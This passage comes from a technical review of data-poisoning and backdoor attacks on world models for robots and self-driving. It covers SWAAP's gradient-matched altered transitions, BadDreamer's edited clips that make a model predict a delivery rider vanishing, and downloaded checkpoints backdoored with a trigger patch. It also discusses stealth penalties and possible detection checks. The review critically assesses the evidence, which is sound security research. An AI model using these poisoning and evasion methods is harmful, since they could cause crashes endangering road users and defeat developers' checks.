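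The formula therefore raises the predicted return by making valuable next states more likely. Suppose a model predicts that a pushed cup will stay on the table with a probability of 0.8 and fall with a probability of 0.2. Staying is worth 10 and falling is worth nothing, so the predicted value is 8. If a small change to the weights raises the probability of staying to 0.81, the logarithm of that probability rises by about 0.01/0.8, or 0.0125. Multiplying this by the outcome's value of 10 and its original probability of 0.8 gives 0.1, so the predicted value rises to 8.1. The formula uses the logarithm because likely outcomes appear more often in the average, and the logarithm's derivative corrects for this by dividing by their probability.

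SWAAP uses the formula to raise the predicted return of the bad policy while lowering that of the best policy found in the model. TD-MPC2 predicts a single next state instead of probabilities, so Hu and colleagues also derive a version of the formula for such models. This version combines how much a small shift in the predicted state would change that state's value with how much a change to the model's weights would shift the predicted state.

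Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) had already derived almost the same formula in *RAMBO-RL*, but for a protective purpose. Their method trains a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further trials in the real environment. It changes the world model to lower the current policy's predicted return, while still requiring accurate predictions of the recorded transitions. The model then predicts low returns for unfamiliar actions, and the policy learns to avoid them. SWAAP is new in combining this gradient with a search for bad plans that look good, and with a way of getting the result into someone else's model through data.

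### Recordings that steer ordinary training

The attacker cannot install the target model, so they have to make the developer's own training move the world model towards it. SWAAP does this with gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *Witches' Brew* (2020).

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each in a direction calculated from the data. Hu and colleagues first calculate the direction the current model's weights would move if it were trained on the target model's predictions. They then adjust the altered next states until the fine-tuning data as a whole produce nearly the same direction. When the developer trains the model on these data in the ordinary way, it moves towards the target model.

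SWAAP matches the direction of the step but not its length, because length varies a lot during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the steps are small enough and the two directions keep agreeing, ordinary training also brings the model closer to the attacker's goal. They call this continued agreement their strongest assumption, since the attack matches directions for one set of weights while training passes through many. It held well enough in their experiments that, with 0.05% of over a million images altered, newly trained networks misclassified a chosen photograph 80% of the time. The assumption should be easier to satisfy in fine-tuning, where the victim starts from the same weights the attacker used and usually stays near them.

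The second aim is to make the altered transitions hard to notice. Even a good world model makes small errors, so a small mismatch between a record and the model's prediction does not look suspicious. SWAAP penalises any alteration that differs in size from the model's ordinary error on the same transition.

Suppose the model's prediction of a cup's position is off by 1 cm. The penalty then favours moving the recorded position by 1 cm. Moving it directly towards the prediction reduces the residual to zero, moving it directly away doubles the residual to 2 cm, and moving it sideways gives about 1.4 cm. Residuals of this size can be hard to distinguish from normal errors. However, the attacker chooses the directions of the moves so that their effects add up in training, while normal errors point in many directions and partly cancel out.

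### Results on TD-MPC2

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on existing TD-MPC2 checkpoints trained on one million clean transitions. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 transitions, 10% of them altered by SWAAP, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They chose settings under which fine-tuning on 5,000 clean transitions did not lower the return, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the results.

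They also ran the same data-altering step with a randomly distorted target to see whether the search for a harmful model mattered. Then they installed the target model directly, which an attacker who can change only the data could not do, to see how much damage it could do by itself. The table shows average returns and their standard deviations across seeds for six of the tasks.

| Simulated task | Clean model | Data altered towards a random target | SWAAP | Target model installed directly |
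|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 868 ± 15 | 826 ± 26 | 775 ± 50 | 307 ± 87 |
| Dog-run | 637 ± 9 | 607 ± 22 | 478 ± 26 | 270 ± 28 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 ± 11 | 830 ± 23 | 806 ± 6 | 389 ± 39 |
| Meta-World push | 1,784 ± 13 | 1,476 ± 142 | 1,641 ± 80 | 1,464 ± 154 |
| Meta-World soccer | 1,724 ± 9 | 1,711 ± 26 | 1,479 ± 96 | 1,555 ± 102 |
| ManiSkill2 stack-cube | 170 ± 16 | 137 ± 13 | 141 ± 18 | 106 ± 23 |

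SWAAP reduced the return by 25% on dog-run and 11% on humanoid-walk, but by only 4% on cheetah-run. Across all twelve tasks, the median fall was about 11%, compared with about 5% for the random target. The average residual of the fine-tuning data stayed close to normal on most tasks, though nine tenths of the records in that average were unaltered.

Meta-World push, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, is a clear exception. The random target lowered the score by 308 points, compared with 143 for SWAAP. The random version was no easier to notice by the paper's own measures, because both versions left the data's average residual almost unchanged and roughly doubled the fine-tuned model's prediction error. At this setting, searching for a harmful model made the attack weaker on push. On stack-cube, the two versions did about the same damage.

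Hu and colleagues also used Push to compare SWAAP with a simpler attack that shifts each recorded next state towards a lower estimated value. At its stronger setting, the simpler attack reduced the return to 1,666, which is too close to SWAAP's 1,641 to distinguish the two attacks' effects. It raised the data's average residual from 0.080 to 0.098, whereas SWAAP barely changed it. The comparison therefore supports the claim that SWAAP is stealthier, but provides little evidence that it is stronger, especially since the random target did more damage than either.

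These results come from a setting that favours stealth over damage. With looser limits on the alterations, SWAAP's effect generally grew well beyond that of the random target, which levelled off. In a separate run on humanoid-walk with a slightly weaker stealth penalty, the same 10% share of altered transitions cut the return to 521 instead of 775. Returns in that run varied greatly between episodes (standard deviation 332).

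### Lower return and physical danger

A lower return does not by itself show that the robot became unsafe. On humanoid-walk, the simulated body could have fallen over or only walked more slowly. On push, the arm might have hit something or left the object a few centimetres from the goal. Hu and colleagues report returns and prediction errors, but no count of falls, collisions or excessive forces.

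SWAAP also gives the attacker little control over what goes wrong. The search minimises total return, so it favours whichever failure reduces reward the most with the least distortion. That failure might be harmless on one robot and dangerous on another. Hu and colleagues list the lack of a targeted version as a limitation. Their results support the narrower claim that a limited number of small changes to recorded outcomes can make a planner perform worse in an unaltered simulated environment.

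### Why altered data do less damage than an altered model

Installing the target model directly usually did far more damage than SWAAP. SWAAP's altered data produced 43% of the direct method's fall in return on dog-run, 17% on humanoid-walk and 7% on cheetah-run. On soccer, SWAAP did more damage, though the difference may be due to chance.

A toy model with a single weight shows why small changes to a few recordings may not produce the prediction an attacker wants. The model predicts how far a cup slides, and all 100 training recordings show a slide of 10 cm. An attacker who can alter ten of them wants the model to predict 9 cm. Because a model trained with squared error predicts the average here, each altered recording would have to show a slide of 0 cm. If the attacker can change each of the ten by only 1 cm, the prediction falls no further than 9.9 cm.

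Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) showed in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that, for linear regression with squared error, even a tiny share of poisoned data can produce any chosen weights if the attacker can make the poison as extreme as they like. SWAAP's stealth penalty rules out such extremes. A neural network gives the attacker more options than the toy model does, because one weight affects many predictions, but the linear result does not cover neural networks.

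Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in image recognition. Adding 3% poisoned data lowered a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.1 percentage points. Overwriting the network's weights directly lowered it by 24.8 points, although this changed the weights less overall than the poisoning did.

Hu and colleagues measured how close SWAAP came to its target on humanoid-walk in a more aggressive test, with 30% of the transitions altered. By their measure of prediction distance, the clean model was 0.15 from the target before fine-tuning, and the poisoned model was 0.11 from it afterwards. They describe this as a substantial portion of the distance, but it is only about a quarter.

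Some targets are harder to reach than others. When the researchers compared attacks that distorted the model by similar amounts, SWAAP did nearly as much damage as direct installation on humanoid-walk, but clearly less on a task in which a simulated hand twirls a pen. The search for a target does not account for whether altered data could produce it, and Hu and colleagues suggest that future work search for the target and the data together.

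The same paper also tested copying the target model's predictions straight into the altered records, without matching gradients. On humanoid-walk, this gave a return of 727, compared with 521 for SWAAP under the same conditions. The difference suggests that gradient matching makes the attack more effective, but the evidence is weak because the standard deviations are 205 and 332.

### Longer plans

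TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead. Hu and colleagues also tried six and nine steps on humanoid-walk, over ten episodes each.

| Candidate plans | Steps ahead | Return, clean model | Return, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3 | 855 ± 62 | 594 ± 203 |
| 512 | 6 | 687 ± 112 | 49 ± 61 |
| 512 | 9 | 37 ± 61 | 41 ± 58 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 875 ± 63 | 656 ± 192 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 812 ± 91 | 87 ± 147 |
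| 1,024 | 9 | 385 ± 287 | 75 ± 92 |

The researchers conclude that the attack tends to be slightly less effective at longer horizons because the clean planner already does poorly there. This fits the case with 512 plans and nine steps, where the clean model earns almost no return, so the attack can't reduce it much. At six steps, however, the clean planner still works, and the attack removes about 90% of its return, compared with 25–30% at three steps. This difference is too large to dismiss, even with so few episodes, and is consistent with prediction errors building up over a rollout. The main experiment, which uses a three-step horizon, may therefore understate the risk to systems that plan further ahead.

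Doubling the number of candidate plans did not protect the robot. With six steps, it raised the poisoned model's return only from 49 to 87.

### Larger datasets and consecutive recordings

Adding clean data reduced the effect of the poisoning but did not eliminate it. Hu and colleagues kept the number of altered transitions at 500 and increased the fine-tuning set from 5,000 to 25,000 transitions, which cut the altered share from 10% to 2%. The return on humanoid-walk rose from 521 to 679, still well below the clean model's 866. In a separate test with 5,000 transitions, altering 5% gave a return of 739 and altering 1% gave 844, the latter within the normal variation between episodes.

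The order of the recordings can also expose the attack. In a continuous log, the state at the end of one step is also the state at the start of the next. If the attacker alters only the copy recorded as an outcome, the two copies no longer match. A developer could find the mismatch by comparing neighbouring records, without a world model or statistics. The main attack therefore works only when the developer stores transitions as separate records or never makes this comparison.

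Hu and colleagues tested a variant in which the attacker writes the altered state both as the end of one transition and as the start of the next. Unlike in the basic scenario, this means changing some starting states too. The altered state is also chosen so that the model can still predict what the robot recorded next. With 5% of the transitions altered, the return on humanoid-walk fell to 784 ± 19, about 10% below the clean model's. Checking that neighbouring records are consistent is therefore worthwhile, but it does not rule out poisoning.

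### Other models and attackers who know less

A small test used DINO-WM, a different kind of world model. On the block-pushing task Push-T, the clean model succeeded in 92% of trials. Installing the target model directly lowered success to 72%, and fine-tuning on data with 15% of the transitions altered lowered it to 77%. The data attack thus caused three quarters of the drop that direct installation caused. The results cover only one task, and Hu and colleagues call them early.

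The researchers also relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's model. They prepared the poisoned data with a TD-MPC2 model trained only on Meta-World soccer, then used those data to fine-tune a different model trained on many tasks. The two models had different encoders, so a latent vector from one would be of little use in the other. The attack therefore altered the raw observations, which also makes the data in this test more like a real log than the data in the main experiment.

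The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on push. But the standard deviations ranged from 382 to 692, and the test used a much weaker stealth penalty. It also had no comparison with random alterations, which did more damage than SWAAP on push in the main experiment. The drops might therefore be due to distorted data in general rather than to the attack transferring successfully.

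Experiments with image classifiers suggest that poison works better against models similar to the one used to prepare it. When Geiping and colleagues prepared poison with one type of network, it succeeded in 45% of trials against the same type, 36% against a related type, and only 8% against a more different design. Preparing the poison with several types of network raised the success rate against that design to 35%. An attacker who does not know which world model a developer uses might also prepare poison with several types of model, though nobody has reported testing this with SWAAP.

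### More than one update

Continual fine-tuning updates a model repeatedly, but Hu and colleagues tested only one update. An unpoisoned second round could correct the model, while a poisoned one could push it further towards the target. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) poisoned two consecutive stages of language model training, learning from example answers and learning from a reward model. Neither attack worked alone, but together they did, which is a reason not to judge each training stage separately. Those stages differ from each other more than two rounds of robot data would, so the result does not show that repeated poisoning of a world model would add up in the same way.

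A poisoned model could also affect what the robot records for the next round of fine-tuning. If the model wrongly predicts that a good plan will fail, the planner stops choosing that plan, so the robot records few transitions that could correct the prediction.

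## Driving videos from which a road user has been erased

SWAAP makes a planner perform worse in general. An attacker who wants a particular kind of accident could instead train a world model to predict that one kind of road user vanishes. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai and colleagues did this by adding edited clips to the fine-tuning data of a driving video model. The model then usually predicted an empty road when a delivery rider in yellow was approaching. The driving module built on that model mostly stopped avoiding the rider, even though it learned from unedited vehicle paths. Unlike the attack by Guo and colleagues, which targets finished driving models through their inputs, *BadDreamer* changes what the model learns. All the tests used recorded clips, and no car, real or simulated, drove the predicted paths.

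### A rider in half of the frames

The clips come from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Each clip has eight front-camera frames, half a second apart. The model receives the first four (the context frames) and learns to predict the last four.

To poison a clip, Shuai and colleagues edited an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the context frames and left the future frames unchanged. They call this "trigger erasure", although nothing is erased. The rider was never on that street, so the original future frames already show the empty road that the attacker wants the model to predict. The inserted rider grows larger while approaching and is lit to match the scene, whether in bright sun or on a wet road. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights to make these clips, so this attack requires less access than SWAAP and visual prompt hijacking, which are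 white-box attacks.

The target was the smallest version of VaViM, a video model that Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025), in *VaViM and VaVAM*, first trained on more than 1,700 hours of driving videos from YouTube. VaViM represents each frame as 576 tokens, each chosen from a learned vocabulary of 16,384 small image patterns, and predicts the tokens one after another. Shuai and colleagues fine-tuned it with the ordinary loss for such models:

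$$\text{loss}(\psi) = -\sum_{i \in \text{future}} \log P_\psi(q_i \mid q_{<i})$$

Here $q_i$ is a token in a future frame, $q_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, and $P_\psi$ is the probability that the model with weights $\psi$ gives to the correct token.

In the fifth frame of a poisoned clip, the correct token shows road in the patch where the rider should be. If the model gives road a probability of only 2%, because riders rarely vanish, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. Raising the probability to 90% cuts this to 0.1. But predicting empty road for every rider would raise the loss on clean clips in which riders stay in view. The model can lower the loss on both kinds of clip by predicting the disappearance only for riders who look like the one in yellow.

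Shuai and colleagues fine-tuned one model on clean data and two on poisoned data, at nominal poisoning rates of 2.5% and 5%, or 853 and 1,707 poisoned clips in each pass through the data. These counts match 2.5% and 5% of the training and validation clips combined. As a share of the 28,130 training clips alone, they are closer to 3% and 6%.

### From the predicted video to the car's path

VaVAM, the driving system built on VaViM, adds an action expert, a smaller network that outputs six waypoints covering the next three seconds. The action expert learns by imitating human drivers' paths. Shuai and colleagues froze each fine-tuned video model and trained an action expert on top of it with clean trajectories.

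They then tested the three systems on clips with the rider in all four context frames. A path counted as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have yielded.

| Fine-tuning data for the video model | Rider missing from all four generated frames | Unsafe path | Both in the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

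The 92.5% is the paper's main success rate for the attack on the world model. The rider was also missing from almost a fifth of the clean model's clips, so poisoning raised the rate by about 74 percentage points. The paper does not say whether a person or a program judged whether the rider was missing.

The paper also does not give the number of test clips. It lists 28 validation clips for the attack at the 5% rate, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%. Eight of the nine percentages in the table match whole numbers out of 80. With 80 clips, the margin of error on the 92.5% would be about 6 points either way, far too small to explain the difference from the clean model.

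### Which representation carries the error

Shuai and colleagues attribute the unsafe paths to a "future-aware representation", a set of internal features that VaViM passes to the action expert. As Bartoccioni and colleagues describe VaVAM, the action expert reads VaViM's features for the frames the camera has already recorded, at every layer of the network, so it does not need a generated frame. The phrase "future-aware" could wrongly suggest that the action expert takes the generated video of an empty road as input.

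The predicted video and the waypoints therefore both depend on the same features. To predict an empty road from a context that includes the rider, VaViM has to process that context somewhat as if the road were clear. The action expert has learned from clean clips to associate such features with driving on. However, the error may not spread to the waypoints, because the early layers may still represent the rider and the action expert can read those too.

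The comparison between the systems is evidence that the error does spread from the video model to the action experts. The action experts all learned from clean trajectories, and the deliberate difference between the systems was the video model's fine-tuning data. A rise in unsafe paths from 17.5% to 90.3% is hard to explain unless the video model's features carry the error. Shuai and colleagues cautiously call the result "consistent with" transfer through the representation. They did not restore individual features to their clean values, as Dai and colleagues did for the run-time attacks described earlier, so the experiment does not show which layers matter.

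The path can be unsafe even when the rider remains in the generated video. With 2.5% poisoning, the video kept the rider in 13.8% of the clips, and the path was unsafe in all of them. With 5% poisoning, the path was unsafe in about 55% of the clips that kept the rider, compared with 6% for the clean model. These shares may rest on only about a dozen clips or fewer for each poisoned model. They fit a system whose action expert does not read the generated frames. A monitor that checks only whether the rider disappears from the predicted video would miss some of the dangerous cases.

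### Other riders and briefer appearances

To find out what activates the backdoor, Shuai and colleagues replaced the rider with similar objects and tested the model with 5% poisoning again.

| Object in the context frames | Missing from the generated frames | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow delivery rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

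The poisoned model responds most to the intended rider, but the rates for the other two are well above the 18.8% and 17.5% that the clean model scored with the yellow rider. The paper gives no clean-model rates for the blue rider or the bicycle, so it is uncertain how much the poison raised those rates. If the clean model has similar rates for all three, the poison also endangers cyclists whom the attacker did not target.

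A second test included clips with the rider in only some of the context frames. At the 5% rate, the share of videos that lost the rider fell from 92.5% to 78.4%. Shuai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor works best when the rider stays in view. The evidence for this is thin, because the clean model's share also fell, from 18.8% to 11.3%, and at the 2.5% rate the rise over the clean model was almost the same in both tests (67 and 66 points).

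The training data don't fit a strict four-frame pattern either. In the 5% setting, 1,500 edited frames supplied 2,613 different training clips. A clip with the rider in all four context frames has to begin with an edited frame, so there can be at most 1,500 such clips, and at least 1,113 must show the rider in fewer of those frames. The paper illustrates a direct comparison of two and four edited frames but reports no success rates for it.

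### Clean scores that are hard to read

On clips without the rider, the poisoned models did no worse than the clean one on the Fréchet inception distance, the paper's measure of video quality, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. The clean model scored 29.5 and the poisoned ones 23.1 and 22.8, where lower is better. There is no obvious reason why poisoning would improve a video model, so the gap may be ordinary variation between training runs.

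The driving results are more puzzling. The average distance between the recorded path and the closest of ten predicted paths was 37.2 for the clean system and about 34 for the poisoned ones. The paper gives no unit. Bartoccioni and colleagues report about 1.0 for a VaVAM of the same size on the same dataset, using the closest of only five paths. The cars in those recordings travel at most about 40 m in three seconds. If the 37.2 is in metres, the clean system could hardly drive at all, and the finding that poisoning did not make it worse would mean little. A different unit may explain the gap.

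The definition of an unsafe path also lacks a unit. A path counts as continuing forward if its last waypoint is at least 1.0 ahead of the car. If that means 1 m, an emergency stop from 36 km/h would count as unsafe, because even a car braking hard needs more than 6 m to stop from that speed. The swerve to the left that the paper shows as the clean system's correct response would probably count as unsafe too. The clean system's rate of 17.5% would then mean that it predicted a near-standstill in most clips, whereas Bartoccioni and colleagues found that VaVAM seldom stops completely or brakes urgently. The poisoning evidently changed the waypoints a great deal, but the reported rates do not establish how many of the new paths would hit the rider.

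### In what sense these clips are clean

The action labels are the paths the vehicles really took, but they can be wrong for the edited images. The human driver carried on because the real street was empty. Shuai and colleagues poison only the video model's data, so the action expert never learns from this mismatch. If a developer also trained the action expert on the edited clips, the real path would demonstrate driving towards a rider.

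Someone who watched a whole poisoned clip could see a rider in the fourth frame and an empty road half a second later. Shuai and colleagues did not test whether reviewers would notice this, and they did not try an object tracker or any other defence. They base their claim of stealth on the scores for video quality and driving without the trigger, which are the checks they assume a developer would run.

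A tracker would need suitable settings to detect the missing rider. *RoboProbe* (2026), a benchmark for robot videos, counts an object as vanished only if the tracker has followed it for at least 12 frames. The poisoned clips have eight frames, and the rider appears in at most four, so that rule could never flag them. *World Consistency Score* (2025) suggests measuring the share of frames in which each object remains present after it first appears, averaged over all objects. A rider present in four of eight frames would score 0.5, but if nine other objects stayed in view throughout, the clip would score 0.95. A check for this attack would have to use the lowest object score in a clip instead of the average.

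It would also have to tolerate genuine disappearances. Road users pass behind lorries, and an oncoming rider close to the car can leave the picture within half a second. *BeyondSight* (2026) notes that annotations in driving datasets such as nuScenes usually stop once a road user is fully hidden or out of sensor range. A developer who relied on those annotations would find many tracks that end even though nobody has been erased. A rider who vanishes from the middle of an open road is a much stronger sign of erasure.

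Two other checks would not require tracking. The nuScenes cars also carried lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and an edited rider would leave no trace in those measurements. The lidar check would not work for the YouTube videos in VaViM's original training data, which come from a single camera. The clips also overlap in time, so the same moment can be an edited context frame in one clip and an untouched future frame in another. Comparing the two copies would expose the edit, much as comparing neighbouring records exposes the basic version of SWAAP. Nobody has reported trying either check on these clips.

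### Beyond recorded clips

The experiments cover one open-source system with a single front camera, and Shuai and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to other designs. A car with lidar or a separate object detector would have another source of evidence about the rider, but whether it avoided the collision would depend on how it combined the two sources.

The rider is a "physical trigger" only in the sense that a real person could dress that way. In the experiments, the rider appeared only through edits to recorded images. *TrojanWorld* went further by placing its trigger object in simulated scenes while the attacked system was in control, but its tasks were robot control, not driving.

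BadDreamer was not tested in closed-loop driving, in which the car's choices change what it sees next. In such a test, the system would receive a new frame every half second, with the rider closer and larger each time. It might keep predicting an empty road until the collision, or it might recover once the rider no longer looked like the one in the edited clips. This kind of test is possible in simulation. Bartoccioni and colleagues ran VaVAM in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes and adds a vehicle on a collision course. The small versions crashed in 44–50% of the frontal tests without any attack, so the effect of a backdoor would have to be measured against an already high crash rate.

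## Pretrained world models that arrive with a backdoor

A developer who downloads a pretrained world model has no poisoned clips to inspect, unlike the victim of BadDreamer. Riaño and colleagues showed in simulation that a downloaded checkpoint can carry a backdoor into a robot's controller even when the developer's data, goals, rewards and controller are clean. In their clearest result, a policy trained inside a backdoored model earned a return of 961 on a walking task, but only 42 when a small patch appeared in the camera image.

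### After the download

The attacker trains the world model, publishes it and then loses all access. The victim can plan with the model by supplying a photograph of the goal and running a standard planner with any settings. Alternatively, the victim can replace the model's reward head with one trained on clean data for their own task, then train a new actor and critic on imagined rollouts, as DreamerV3 does. The trigger never appears in the victim's training, so the robot first encounters it during deployment.

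The attacker in *TrojanWorld* has an easier job than Riaño and colleagues' attacker, who has to prepare for an actor that does not exist yet. In *TrojanWorld*, the actor or planner is already fixed, so the attacker can keep adjusting the world model until the actor or planner produces the wanted action.

### Why a chosen latent state is not enough

An obvious way to build such a backdoor is to make the model mistake any image with the trigger for some other scene. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) did this to image encoders that other people reuse. The altered encoder gave triggered images nearly the same features as photographs of a chosen class, such as stop signs. A classifier gives the same answer for the same features, so one that somebody else later trained on the encoder's features put triggered images in that class, with a success rate of 99% in one test on traffic signs.

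A robot's action depends on more than the world model's latent state. A planner starting from that state searches for a plan that reaches the current goal, which can change with every episode. A policy's action in that state depends on what the victim rewarded during training.

*TrojanWorld* includes a comparison attack that only maps triggered images to a fixed latent state. On two simulated control tasks, this attack reduced the average distance between DreamerV3's actions and the target action from 0.96 to 0.72, while the full TrojanWorld attack reduced it to 0.03. With TD-MPC2, which searches for a new plan at every step, the comparison attack reduced the distance only from 0.88 to 0.87, while the full attack reduced it to 0.22. Another comparison attack trained the reward head to overestimate the target action's reward. This barely affected DreamerV3, whose actor does not use predicted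 rewards once trained, and it would not work if the victim replaced the reward head.

### Making every other action fail

For victims who train a policy, Riaño and colleagues also change what the model predicts after each action. Let $e$ be the encoder, $f$ the transition model, $T(o)$ an image with the trigger and $a^+$ the target action. The attacker chooses a latent state $z^+$, called the anchor, and a second one far away from it, $z^-$, called the trap. Besides learning to predict ordinary recordings, the model learns four things:

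- $e(T(o)) \approx z^+$: any image with the trigger maps to the anchor, whatever else the camera sees.
- $f(z^+, a^+) \approx z^+$: the target action keeps the robot at the anchor.
- $f(z^+, a) \approx z^-$: any other action leads to the trap.
- $f(z^-, a) \approx z^-$: the trap is hard to leave, whatever the robot does next.

Suppose the victim's reward head gives the anchor 0.5 points per step and the trap nothing. Over 15 imagined steps from the anchor, repeating the target action earns 7.5 points, while starting with any other action earns none. Some of the victim's imagined rollouts, which start from clean images, pass close to the anchor, so the actor learns to take the target action there without ever seeing the trigger. When the trigger later appears in front of the camera, the encoder encodes the image as the anchor and the actor takes the target action.

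Daze and visual transition hijacking also make actions other than the target action fail. But this attack stores the failure in the model's weights, so the victim's rollouts can start from unaltered images.

The attacker does not know what the victim will reward, which restricts the choice of anchor. If the anchor were a state with a very high return, the policy would move toward it in normal use and take the target action without any trigger. If the anchor were unlike anything in the recordings, imagined rollouts would not pass near it and the policy would never learn what to do there. Riaño and colleagues therefore used a typical state as the anchor.

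The attack also requires the victim's new reward head to give the trap a low score. Clean recordings contain nothing like the trap, so the reward head has to extrapolate. The score was evidently low enough on the tasks Riaño and colleagues tested, where rewards never fall below zero. If a task's reward consisted mostly of penalties, a meaningless state might score better than the anchor, and avoiding the target action would then earn the policy more reward. They did not test such a task.

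### Reshaping the cost of plans

The attack on planners targets LeWorldModel, a small world model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained on images and actions without any rewards. Its planner uses the cross-entropy method and gives each candidate plan the cost

$$C = \| \hat z_H - z_g \|^2$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the latent state that the model predicts for the end of the plan and $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal photograph. The attacker does not know the goal in advance, so the target action has to win for many different goals.

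In this invented example, the planner picks the plan with the smallest predicted squared distance from the goal. The trigger makes the model map the image of a block-pushing task to an anchor 4 units from the goal. The model predicts that the target action leaves the scene unchanged, so repeating it gives a squared distance of 4², or 16. Without the backdoor, the model would predict that a good push ends 1 unit from the goal, and the planner would pick the push with a squared distance of 1. For the planner to pick the target action instead, the backdoored model has to predict that the same push ends further from the goal than the anchor. If it predicts 5 units, the push has a squared distance of 25, so the planner picks the target action over the push even though it is still a bad plan.

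Riaño and colleagues set these costs through training. They run an imitation of the planner's search on triggered images, measure how far the resulting plan is from the target action, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. They need an imitation because the real search keeps only its best candidates, and that sharp cut-off provides no gradient to train with.

The imitation also has to cover several rounds of search. The real planner executes the average of its best candidates after the final round, so the target action must keep ranking above the other candidates as the search narrows. When the researchers trained against only the best candidate from a single round, the real planner followed the target action for roughly one step of each plan.

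*TrojanWorld* uses a more direct method for planners. It compares plans that differ only in their first action and raises the target action's score above those of its strongest competitors. TD-MPC2 executes only that first action before it plans again. LeWorldModel's planner carries out its whole plan of 25 simulated movements before it receives a new image, so one image with the trigger can misdirect all 25.

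### Results with a planner

Riaño and colleagues tested four simulated tasks: aligning a two-jointed arm (Reacher), crossing between two rooms (TwoRoom), pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). They ran 50 episodes for each of several random seeds. As a control, they also showed the trigger to clean models. These models had an extra round of training on clean data, so their normal success rates differ slightly from those in the first column.

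| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Control: clean model without and with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81% | 78.0% | 10.7% | 81%, 52% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 86.7% | 28.7% | 87%, 87% |
| PushT | 90% | 82.0% | 1.3% | 96%, 94% |
| Cube | 72% | 66.7% | 24.7% | 68%, 60% |

The control on PushT is convincing because the trigger lowered the clean model's performance by only two percentage points. On Reacher, the trigger alone lowered the clean model's performance by 29 points, so the backdoor accounts only for the part of the fall from 78% to 10.7% that lies below about 52%. The trigger did not push the robot towards the target action in any of the controls. The average cosine similarity between the robot's action and the target action was about zero in the controls, compared with 0.95 for the backdoored model on Reacher, 0.89 on TwoRoom,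 0.88 on PushT and 0.69 on Cube.

Success rates with the trigger were higher on TwoRoom and Cube because the attacker's target action happened to be compatible with some of the goals. The higher rates are therefore not evidence of weaker control, although control was weaker on Cube. Riaño and colleagues count four of the five action dimensions there as controlled because their averages came within 0.2 of the target, but averages can hide a lot of variation between steps. In one reported Cube run, fewer than half of the triggered steps had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

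A victim might not notice that the backdoored model succeeds less often than a clean one when the trigger is absent. The largest drop is 8 points, on PushT, and 50 trials would not be enough to establish a difference of that size. Published scores for clean models are also an unreliable basis for comparison. *LeWAM* (2026), which compares LeWorldModel with a newer design, reports success rates for LeWorldModel of 92.4% on PushT but only 63.8% on Cube, lower than the backdoored model's rate on Cube.

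To keep the backdoor hidden, Riaño and colleagues had to preserve the model's ordinary predictions. The changes around the anchor distorted those predictions several steps ahead, so the team added terms that keep the model's longer clean rollouts close to those of the original. Without these terms, normal success on TwoRoom was 36% instead of 84%.

### Results with a newly trained policy

The other attack used DreamerV3 and simulated bodies that walk or run. For each training run, the researchers report results for the version of the policy that did best without the trigger, which is the one an unsuspecting victim would keep.

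| Task | Return, clean model | Return, backdoored model, no trigger | Return, backdoored model, trigger | Action dimensions controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 958 ± 18 | 961 ± 2 | 42 | 6 of 6 |
| Cheetah run | 874 ± 7 | 861 ± 3 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Quadruped walk | 697 ± 30 | 519 ± 22 | 209 ± 47 | 8 of 12 |
| Walker run | 491 ± 69 | 445 ± 10 | 40 | 4 of 6 |

On Walker walk and Cheetah run, the policy took the target action at every triggered step and performed normally otherwise. The same trigger had almost no effect on policies trained in clean models, whose returns stayed at 940 on Walker walk and fell from 887 to 875 on Cheetah run. Most of the backdoored DreamerV3 checkpoints passed the usual checks on clean data, and moderate retraining on clean data did not stop the triggered collapse.

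Quadruped walk was harder to attack, which Riaño and colleagues attribute to its twelve action dimensions. The backdoored model reduced the victim's return by about a quarter, a warning sign to anyone who knows a clean model's normal return, but someone with only the downloaded checkpoint doesn't know it. The clean baseline also varied. In the control test the clean model scored 591, and the backdoored model's 519 is only 12% below that.

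In the walker run experiment, the attacker guessed the task wrongly. The attacker had prepared the world model for walking, but the victim used it to train the same body to run. With the trigger present, the cosine similarity between the policy's actions and the attacker's target was 0.33, because the policy drove four joints to the target and the other two to almost exactly the opposite. The robot still locked into a fixed pose, though not the one the attacker had chosen, and its return fell from 445 to 40.

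Riaño and colleagues suspect that the actor settled on a pose more natural for running, but they did not test this. If the result holds more widely, an attacker has to know the task to cause a specific movement, but may need to know only the robot's body to make it fail.

On Walker walk, the triggered return was 42 whether the victim's imagined rollouts were 5, 15 or 25 steps long, so rollout length did not affect the hijacking. But it did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. At 5 steps, the backdoored and clean models gave almost the same normal return (926 and 929), while at 25 steps they gave 659 and 899. Longer rollouts have more chances to reach the parts of the model that the attacker changed, so a developer who trains with them would be more likely to notice a problem.

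### While the trigger is in view

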